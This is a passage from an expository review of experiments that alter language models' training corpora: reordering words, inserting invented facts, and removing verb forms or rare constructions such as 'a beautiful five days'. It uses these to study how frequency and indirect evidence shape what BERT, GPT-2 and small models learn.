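Changing word order separates n-gram counts from co-occurrence counts. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) describes swapping phrases within English and Japanese sentences to create versions of each language with a different word order. Every word stays in its sentence, so term frequencies and sentence-level co-occurrence counts stay the same while many n-gram counts change. Deleting strings, as in the earlier experiment on verbatim completion, lowers all of these counts together.

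Researchers can also change one part of the corpus at a time, as Chan and colleagues did when they evened out country mentions separately in the natural and synthetic text.

### Adding facts that nobody has written about

An invented fact does not appear in the training data until the researcher adds it, so earlier mentions cannot affect the result. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted invented facts into training text a set number of times. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

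This is much faster than the learning that Kandpal and colleagues observed. The 2026 study suggests that they may have overcounted by including documents that mention the names but not the fact. That probably explains only part of the difference. If only a third of the counted documents answer the question, as in their hand check, a question with 10,000 documents would still have about 3,300 that answer it, yet the largest BLOOM model got only slightly more than half of such questions right. The test format may also contribute, because choosing from a list of answers is easier than producing the exact name.

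*Train Once, Answer All* reduces the computation needed for such experiments by running several of them in a single pretraining run. In one, an algorithm adjusted the number of inserted texts about fictional knowledge during training to keep the model's score near a target. The model acquired the knowledge, but this design makes it hard to say how many texts it needed, because the number inserted depended on the model's score as well as affecting it. The researchers also caution that a small language model wrote the texts, which may make them less informative than natural ones.

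### Common verbs and common competitors

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence, chooses the English verb form that matches the subject ("the section adds", but "the sections add"). They trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia so that they could change the text, varying one frequency at a time to see its effect.

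Nonsense sentences, such as one about a sheepdog that reviews an effect, give no clue to the correct verb form except the subject. BERT trained on the unaltered text made mistakes in 62.5% of these sentences when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and in 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. But a form that is common in absolute terms also tends to be more common than its competitor, so this result couldn't show whether absolute or relative frequency mattered.

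Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training data, then added back as many as they wanted. For one set of models, each verb's singular and plural forms occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. For another set, one form occurred either 100 or 1,000 times, while the other occurred between 1 and 10,000 times. Errors on the first form rose as the other became more common, even though BERT had seen the first form just as often. Both absolute and relative frequency therefore affect the model's choices.

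The two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from BERT's internal representation of it. The classifiers made fewer errors on verbs that BERT had processed more often, which fits the hypothesis that models represent common words better. When the wrong form of the verb was more common, the classifiers did no worse, but BERT chose that form more often. This fits the hypothesis that models tend to choose common words as answers. The classifier results can't prove that BERT uses the information the classifiers found, but the contrast between the two effects is much more informative than a single correlation between frequency and accuracy.

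A fine-tuning experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) shows why the number of added examples matters as well as the ratio. English speakers say "explain it to me" but not "explain me it", and one theory is that hearing the first form teaches people to avoid the second. The researchers took ten verbs with two such forms and tripled the frequency of either the conventional or the unconventional form in GPT-2's fine-tuning text. Tripling the conventional form had an effect of 0.73 on the study's scale, and tripling the unconventional form had an effect of 0.29 in the opposite direction. They argue that this asymmetry rules out simple sensitivity to frequency.

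Suppose a verb has 90 conventional sentences and 10 unconventional ones. Tripling the conventional sentences adds 180, while tripling the unconventional ones adds only 20. If tripling the conventional sentences has the larger effect, the reason could be that it adds more examples. Adding the same number of sentences in both conditions would test this.

### Learning a construction after its removal

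Wei and colleagues also found that BERT could handle subject–verb pairs that were absent from its training data. In nonsense sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for subjects and verbs that never appeared in the same training sentence and 15.6% for those that did. A table of subject–verb pairs would be wrong half the time on the absent pairs, so BERT must have learned something more general from other text.

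Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for other text that helps models learn a rare construction. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" oddly goes with a plural noun. Their corpus of 100 million words contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its sentences and other utterances. They trained small models on the full corpus and on a version without the phrases, adding other text to keep the amount of training the same.

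They tested the models on about 2,000 new examples that people had rated as acceptable. A model got an example right if it scored the correct version above four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days". The score adjusts for how common the individual words are. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and those trained without any examples of the construction still got 47%.

A model that scored the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. That is a fairer baseline than the 6.25% chance level Misra and Mahowald give, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. The result is still well above 20%.

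The search could have missed some examples, so the researchers tested how much difference a few would make. They rewrote 300 of the phrases in an ungrammatical word order and found that this barely affected the models' scores on either order. They also trained models on text in which *all* the phrases had the order "five beautiful a days". Those models got 37% right on that order and about 43% on the real construction, which they were not trained on, so something else in the corpus must have supported the real construction.

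Misra and Mahowald removed other constructions from the training data as well as the one they were testing. Removing phrases such as "a few days", and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go", made the models give lower scores to the tested construction. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference. Removing a much larger amount of random text lowered the scores less than removing the first two kinds, so the loss of text alone can't explain the effect. When the training data included the tested construction, removing the related phrases had much less effect.

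A corpus can therefore contain evidence about a construction, as about a fact, even when its count is zero. The relevant count here included more than 100,000 examples of related phrases, which a search for the construction itself would miss. Misra and Mahowald knew which phrases to count only because linguists had already proposed how they are related to the construction.

In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which makes "a beautiful five days" more predictable than "a five beautiful days". Making the two equally common in that position lowered the models' scores considerably. It also affected a model based on four-word sequences, which the other deletions had mostly left unaffected. But that model got none of the test examples right even with the full corpus, so short sequences can't explain everything the neural models learned.

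Misra and Mahowald also held the count fixed and changed the variety. They divided the 2,448 examples in half by how varied their words were and trained models on each half. Models trained on the more varied adjectives or nouns gave higher scores to new examples, but the variety of numbers made little difference. The count was 1,224 in every case, so it can't explain these differences.

*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) applied a similar method to a much more common choice, between "give the book to her" and "give her the book". English speakers' preferred order depends partly on the lengths of the two phrases. Small models showed length preferences even when their training text contained no sentences of either type. The researchers also reordered phrases in the training sentences by length to control indirect evidence about length, and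 concluded that general properties of the language contribute to the preference. Counting only sentences with "give" and similar verbs would miss that contribution.
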